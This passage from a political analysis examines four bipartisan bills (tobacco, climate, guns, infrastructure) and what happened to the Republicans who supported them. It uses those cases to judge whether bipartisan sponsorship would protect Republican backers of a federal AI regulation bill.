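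According to Time, the industry played a large part in Lott's reversal. On 9 June, Republican senators received a poll in which voters rejected the McCain bill 57 percent to 34. The industry had paid for part of the poll, and the questions described the bill unfavourably. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who ran the party's Senate campaigns, then told Lott that the party's candidates were safe and that the companies were promising advertisements to defend senators accused of killing the bill. A complaint to the FEC also alleged that the companies had promised the advertisements, but it relied on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the promise.

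The reported offer was to defend the bill's opponents. Cross-party sponsorship is supposed to deter attacks on a bill's supporters, but it doesn't stop an industry from rewarding those who oppose it. A Republican who was undecided about McCain's bill could expect the industry's help after voting no, and McCain's partnership with Democrats didn't make that help less attractive.

The donors' influence is hard to separate from Lott's own judgement. The party depended on tobacco money as much in April, when he was advancing the bill, as in June, when he killed it. But his estimate of the political danger had changed, partly because of industry-funded polling and advertising. *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…*, an analysis by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, found that senators who consistently opposed the bill had received far more tobacco money than its supporters. But companies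 also give to politicians who already agree with them, and some of the opponents represented tobacco farmers.

McCain did not suffer for leading the bill. Arizona re-elected him that November, and his party nominated him for president ten years later.

### Climate, 2009–10

The Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey wrote a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The House passed it 219–212 on 26 June 2009, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats voting against it. The bill would have failed without the Republican votes, as Grist (2009) noted.

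All eight except Chris Smith of New Jersey represented districts that Barack Obama had carried the year before, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feelin’ the Heat*. The Swing State Project, an elections blog, rated four of the districts as leaning Democratic. These members had to please voters well outside their party. In a leaked recording, Dave Reichert of Washington told local Republican officials that he had cast some environmental votes to keep environmentalists from running against him. Mike Castle of Delaware gave a reason of principle, saying he had agonised "about the cost of doing nothing", according to Scientific American's *Rebel Republicans break rank to back House climate bill*.

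Inside Climate News' *Thriving Political Careers for GOP’s Turncoat “Cap and Tax 8”* reported that conservative commentators immediately attacked the eight Republicans, and that Reichert's primary opponent accused them of voting to enslave Americans. A year after the vote, none had lost a primary. Blue Mass Group (2010), a political blog, took this as a sign that Republicans could vote for environmental laws without the Tea Party punishing them.

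That was premature. In September 2010, Castle lost Delaware's Republican Senate primary to Christine O'Donnell, a Tea Party candidate, who then lost the general election to the Democrat Chris Coons. Mark Kirk won a Senate seat in Illinois, but only after saying he would vote in the Senate against the bill he had supported in the House. John McHugh had left Congress to become Obama's Secretary of the Army. The other five won re-election to the House in 2010.

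Kirk's reversal shows that a coalition can lose a member even if no one defeats him. He voted for the bill while representing a Democratic-leaning suburban district, but stopped supporting it once he needed the votes of Republicans across Illinois.

The main donor campaign came from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that the industrialists Charles and David Koch helped found and finance. It asked politicians to pledge to oppose any climate bill that increased the government's net revenue. A signed pledge makes it politically risky to join a coalition later, because opponents can show voters the signature. The donors did not need to know which bill would come up or who would sponsor it.

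In the Senate, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina worked on a climate bill with the Democrat John Kerry and the independent Joe Lieberman. A county Republican party in his state censured him in November 2009, partly for that work. He left the talks in April 2010, saying that Democratic leaders planned to take up immigration first. This may have been his real reason or a pretext. The Senate never voted on the bill.

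Bob Inglis, a House Republican from the same state, lost his primary runoff that June by more than two to one. He had voted against the Waxman–Markey bill, though people often cite him as a casualty of climate politics. He had instead sponsored a carbon tax that would return the money through lower payroll taxes, with one cosponsor from each party. The bill raised no net revenue, so it was compatible with the wording of the donors' pledge, but neither this nor its bipartisan sponsorship protected him. He had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout and opposing the "surge" of troops in Iraq. His Republican cosponsor, Jeff Flake of Arizona, won a Senate seat two years later, so sponsoring the bill can't have been enough by itself to defeat a candidate.

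The coalition's failure has several other explanations, including the recession and the fight over Obama's health care law. The recession made people more worried about energy prices, and unemployment was still rising when the Senate took up the issue. But unemployment was already high when the House passed the bill, so the economy doesn't easily explain why the Senate talks failed the following spring. The health care fight fits the timing better. It occupied the Senate for much of the time in between, and the law passed without a Republican vote, which made any other deal with Obama harder for Republicans to defend at home.

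The Tea Party grew over the same months and gave conservative voters a way to remove members such as Inglis. The movement is hard to treat as an alternative to the donor explanation, because Americans for Prosperity promoted it and helped organise its protests. The donors may have strengthened a revolt that would have happened without them.

Democratic opposition also mattered. Gene Taylor, a Mississippi Democrat who voted against the climate bill, said many colleagues had "walked the plank" for a bill that would never become law. He still lost his seat in November 2010, when Republicans gained more than 60 House seats. His defeat is a reason to be careful about blaming other members' losses on their votes for the bill.

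### Guns, 2022

After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Republican senators John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina negotiated the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act with Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Kyrsten Sinema. The law paid for mental health care and school security, extended background checks on gun buyers under 21, and strengthened penalties for gun trafficking.

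The National Rifle Association and Donald Trump, who was then out of office, opposed the bill. But McConnell, by then the Senate Republican leader, voted for it, and it passed 65–33 with 15 Republican votes. President Biden signed it 32 days after the shooting, as Cornyn recalled in the Congressional Record (2026). That left opponents much less time to break up the coalition than the tobacco companies had in 1998.

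The 15 senators fared as follows:

| What happened next | Senators |
|---|---|
| Were already retiring when they voted | Blunt, Burr, Portman, Toomey |
| Won re-election in November 2022 | Murkowski, Young |
| Later decided not to run again | Romney in 2024; Ernst, McConnell and Tillis in 2026 |
| Won renomination in 2026 | Capito, Collins, Graham |
| Lost renomination in 2026 | Cassidy, Cornyn |

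Todd Young's primary took place before the vote, so only six of the 15 have faced a primary since. Four of the six survived, including Lisa Murkowski, who was very unlikely to lose because four candidates advance from Alaska's all-party primary.

Cornyn is the most important case because he led the negotiations and his opponents used the law against him. In May 2026 he lost a runoff to Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, by about 64 percent to 35, according to HPPR's *Texas runoff results* (2026). Houston Public Media's *Ken Paxton cruises to big win against incumbent Sen. John Cornyn* (2026) reported that Paxton had attacked him for working with Democrats and failing to support Trump at important moments. Paxton's supporters told reporters that the gun law was a betrayal. They also said Cornyn should have helped end the filibuster so that Republicans could pass the voting restrictions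 Trump wanted, according to KIOS's *Texas Republicans nominate Ken Paxton for Senate seat, ousting incumbent John Cornyn* (2026).

Activists on each side of the gun debate drew the conclusion that suited them. The National Association for Gun Rights boasted in *Texas Primaries Set the Tone for Gun Owners in 2026* (2026) of its long campaign to expose Cornyn's record, and Workman (2026), in *Did Texas Gun Owners ‘Do In’ Sen. John Cornyn*, relayed the argument that gun owners had ended his career. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, said before the runoff, in *The Gun Lobby’s Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026), that the law had not hurt him at all.

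Giffords had the better evidence. In its poll of Texas Republicans, only 5 percent remembered hearing about the law during the campaign, and gun rights ranked tenth out of 11 issues. Attacks on Cornyn over guns were less effective than attacks calling him disloyal to Trump or a Republican in name only. The leading gun groups had promised to make the primary a referendum on his record, but they had run no advertisements against him.

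Still, Giffords wants Republicans to believe that they can safely defy the gun lobby, and its poll can't rule out an indirect effect. A voter who had forgotten the law might still have thought of Cornyn as a senator who makes deals with Democrats. The poll also suggests that a group trying to punish a lawmaker for a bill should attack the lawmaker over something else, as the AI networks have usually done. If such attacks work, voters who turn against the lawmaker won't mention the bill when pollsters ask why.

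Giffords compared Cornyn with Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman who lost his primary a week before Cornyn lost his. Gun groups praised Massie lavishly but gave him only $2,000 and ran no advertisements for him. Trump had endorsed both men's opponents, which explains the two defeats better than the gun lobby's preferences do.

Even so, Trump's endorsement may not have decided the Texas race. He backed Paxton only a week before the runoff, and most polls over the previous 13 months had shown Paxton ahead or tied. Senate Republican leaders supported Cornyn, and he and allied groups spent roughly $109 million on advertising, according to CultureMap Dallas. The proposed defence of AI sponsors assumes that party leaders' support is valuable, but Cornyn, a four-term senator, had that support and still lost the primary.

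Republicans then lost Cornyn's seat. James Talarico beat Paxton in November, ending more than three decades of Republican victories in statewide Texas elections, as Jackson (2026) reported in *Democrat James Talarico to flip Texas Senate seat in historic upset*. Cornyn's supporters had warned of this during the primary. Castle's primary defeat in 2010 had likewise kept Republicans from winning a Senate seat. Primary voters in both states knew of the risk and chose the challenger anyway.

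Bill Cassidy of Louisiana finished third in his primary in May, behind two challengers, one backed by Trump. Reports of his defeat focused on his vote to convict Trump in the 2021 impeachment trial. Morgan (2026), in *Republican Sen. Cassidy, Who Supported Trump Impeachment, Loses Re-Election Bid*, described the result as part of Trump's retribution campaign. Cassidy lost even though he had helped negotiate the infrastructure law and told voters about the money it brought to the state, according to OPB's *Louisiana senator who voted to convict Trump loses Republican primary* (2026).

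The senators Trump supported did much better. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia won 66.5 percent in a closed primary with his endorsement, as Adams reported in *Capito wins overwhelmingly in GOP Senate primary, Anderson to provide Democratic challenge*, and she won again in November. Lindsey Graham, also endorsed by Trump, won his South Carolina primary outright with 59.1 percent, according to Artvoice's *Lindsey Graham Wins Republican Primary Against Challenger* (2026), but died in July, before the general election. Trump may prefer to endorse candidates who are likely to win, so these results probably exaggerate the value of his support. But they show that Republican voters could forgive a vote for the gun law.

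Susan Collins of Maine won renomination but lost in November. Her opponent accused her of enabling Trump, and voters were angry about the war with Iran and fuel prices, according to NEPM's *Susan Collins concedes to Troy Jackson in Maine Senate race* (2026). Her reputation as a centrist did not make up for her party's unpopularity. A Republican in a marginal seat who risks working with Democrats can therefore still lose the general election.

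Tillis announced his retirement in 2025, after Trump attacked him for opposing a tax and spending bill, so his support for the gun law was never tested in a primary. He and Cornyn defended the law on the Senate floor in July 2026, when neither faced another primary. Cornyn said they had known "there would be a political price to be paid".

### Infrastructure, 2021

Trump also opposed Biden's $1.2 trillion infrastructure bill, but 19 Republican senators, including McConnell, voted for it in August 2021. The House passed it 228–206 in November, with 13 Republicans voting for it and six Democrats voting against it. Without Republican votes, Biden could lose only three Democrats (The Washington Times, 2021), so the bill would have failed if the 13 Republicans had opposed it.

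The pressure on those 13 members came mainly from politicians rather than donors. Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, but House Republican leaders urged their members to vote no, and Trump said those who voted yes should be ashamed. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia posted the 13 members' office telephone numbers and promised to support challengers to them, according to Axios' *The infrastructure Republicans* (2021). Don Bacon of Nebraska replied that she "wouldn't do too well in Omaha".

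Some Republicans also talked about taking away the 13 members' committee posts. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that he did not think the threat was real. He had been involved in the infrastructure talks since April, when he met governors and members of both parties to outline what they would accept.

| Fate by the end of 2022 | Members |
|---|---|
| Had already decided to leave before the vote | Gonzalez, Kinzinger, Reed |
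| Announced their retirement afterwards | Katko, Upton |
| Died in office | Young of Alaska |
| Lost a primary | McKinley |
| Won a primary and the general election | Bacon, Fitzpatrick, Garbarino, Malliotakis, Smith, Van Drew |

Steve Carra, whom Trump had endorsed against Fred Upton in Michigan two months before the infrastructure vote, told Good Morning America that the vote brought him only a small increase in donations. Upton had also voted to impeach Trump, and a new district map would have put him in a primary against another Republican incumbent, so the infrastructure vote was only one of several reasons for him to retire. When John Katko of New York announced that he was leaving Congress, Trump celebrated with "another one bites the dust", according to Deltaplex News. Katko had also negotiated a proposal for a bipartisan commission on the January 6 attack.

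David McKinley of West Virginia was the only one of the 13 to lose a primary in 2022. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported that his opponents used his vote for the infrastructure law against him, although the law was paying for roads, water systems and the cleanup of coal mines in his state. But West Virginia had lost a House seat, so he was also running against another incumbent, Alex Mooney, whom Trump had endorsed. McKinley, like Katko, had supported the January 6 commission.

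Capito, who also represented West Virginia and voted for both the infrastructure and gun laws, won easily four years after McKinley lost. But she had Trump's endorsement and did not face another incumbent. The state's Republican voters evidently did not consider those votes disqualifying, though the votes may have mattered less to them after four years.

Bloomberg Government's *Bye-Bye Bipartisanship. Number of House Dealmakers Dwindling* reported that McKinley had worked on a bill to cut power plant emissions with Kurt Schrader, an Oregon Democrat who lost a primary to a more progressive candidate in the same month as McKinley's defeat. Both men lost to challengers from their own parties, although neither defeat was mainly about that bill.

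It is also hard to attribute these members' trouble to the infrastructure vote alone. The five most bipartisan Republicans still in Congress, as ranked by The Lugar Center, all voted for the bill, so primary voters who disliked one of them could also object to years of cooperation with Democrats.

### How often members paid

The later elections of the tobacco bill's other Republican supporters are harder to trace than McCain's. For the other three bills, the simplest measure is how many of the Republicans who supported them later lost a primary. The climate and infrastructure figures cover the next election, and the gun figures run to the end of 2026.

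| Bill | Republicans who crossed over | Faced a later primary | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 8 | 7 | 1 (Castle) |
| Guns | 15 | 6 | 2 (Cassidy, Cornyn) |
| Infrastructure | 13 | 7 | 1 (McKinley) |
| **Total** | **36** | **20** | **4** |

Four defeats in 20 primaries is a lot for incumbents, who rarely lose primaries. But other causes contributed to all four defeats, and in Cassidy's case the impeachment vote clearly mattered more than the gun law. The 20 primaries also include two of Chris Smith's, because he broke with his party on both climate and infrastructure, and he won renomination each time.

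The count leaves out members who retired to avoid losing. After their votes, Katko, Upton, Romney, Ernst, McConnell and Tillis all decided to leave Congress. If all six left because they expected to lose, the total would be ten out of 26, or 38 percent. That figure is too high, since McConnell was in his eighties and Tillis had quarrelled with Trump over another bill. The count also leaves out Republicans who wanted to support these bills but were too afraid to. They would be the best evidence that punishment works.

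Four selected cases also cannot show how often bipartisan sponsorship would protect supporters of AI bills. The cases are famous partly because the coalitions were unusual or the defeats were dramatic. A sample of ordinary bipartisan bills would include many that nobody remembered at the next election.

Leading a bill does not seem to have been consistently riskier than voting for it. Cornyn lost after leading the gun talks, but McCain and Fitzpatrick kept their seats after taking leading roles on tobacco and infrastructure, and McKinley lost after only voting for a bill.

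### Donors and party leaders

The cases are more useful for comparing the people who applied the pressure.

| Bill | Organised donors and interest groups | Republican leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Cigarette companies spent about $40M on advertising | Lott advanced the bill, then killed it | Failed in the Senate |
| Climate | Americans for Prosperity circulated a pledge | Congressional leaders opposed it | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
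| Guns | Gun-rights groups opposed it | McConnell supported it, Trump opposed it | Became law |
| Infrastructure | Many business groups supported it | McConnell supported it, House leaders and Trump opposed it | Became law |

The two bills that McConnell voted for as Senate leader became law, although a powerful lobby opposed one of them, while the two that lacked the Republican Senate leader's support failed. Leaders tend to join coalitions that are already likely to win, so McConnell may have voted for the bills partly because they were likely to pass. But the tobacco bill also looked likely to pass until Lott withdrew his support.

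A Senate leader's approval of a bill did not protect the members who voted for it. McConnell had voted for the gun law, and his successor, John Thune, led the party in the Senate when Cornyn lost. The Republicans who lost primaries after voting with Democrats on guns or infrastructure all faced an opponent whom Trump preferred by the end of the race. On AI, Thune has been negotiating a bill that Trump says is unnecessary. If these cases are a guide, Thune could help the bill pass but be unable to protect its Republican supporters in their primaries.

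Donors had less visible influence over elections than over legislation. The tobacco companies helped to change Lott's mind, but there is no sign that they ended McCain's career. Gun groups spent almost nothing against Cornyn. None of the four primary defeats was caused mainly by an industry that had opposed the bill. This is some reassurance for AI sponsors, but the gun groups' restraint is weak evidence that a network willing to spend $8 million against Alex Bores would hold back.

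### How AI differs

The tobacco companies were united against McCain's bill, and health groups could not match their advertising. AI companies and their executives, by contrast, finance both sides. Bores had more super PAC money behind him than against him, and Public First Action has a committee for Republican primaries. A Republican who supports an AI bill could therefore have a wealthy defender, which McCain's allies lacked. But Cornyn's race suggests that money offers limited protection, since he lost despite having far more than any AI network has offered a single candidate.

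The tobacco and gun bills also had popular aims, so public support for AI rules may not be the advantage it appears to be. After McCain's bill died, Democratic pollsters said that more than two-thirds of voters still wanted some tobacco bill. In Giffords' poll, between 64 and 90 percent of Texas Republicans supported each major provision of the gun law. Voters can like a policy and still reject a bill after an advertising campaign, or vote against its sponsor for another reason.

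Like the cigarette companies, many AI companies want a federal law if it protects them from something worse. The cigarette companies wanted immunity from lawsuits, and they abandoned the tobacco bill once it offered too little protection. Leading the Future wants relief from state laws. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force, so it may lose the industry's support.

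The most important difference between these four cases and an AI bill is the president's position. Clinton, Obama and Biden each wanted the bills that reached Congress, so nobody threatened a veto, and the Republicans who crossed over did not have to defy a president from their own party. A Republican who votes for an AI bill in 2027 will probably have to defy Trump. Trump was out of office when he helped to defeat McKinley. He can now veto the bill as well as endorse challengers to the Republicans who support it.
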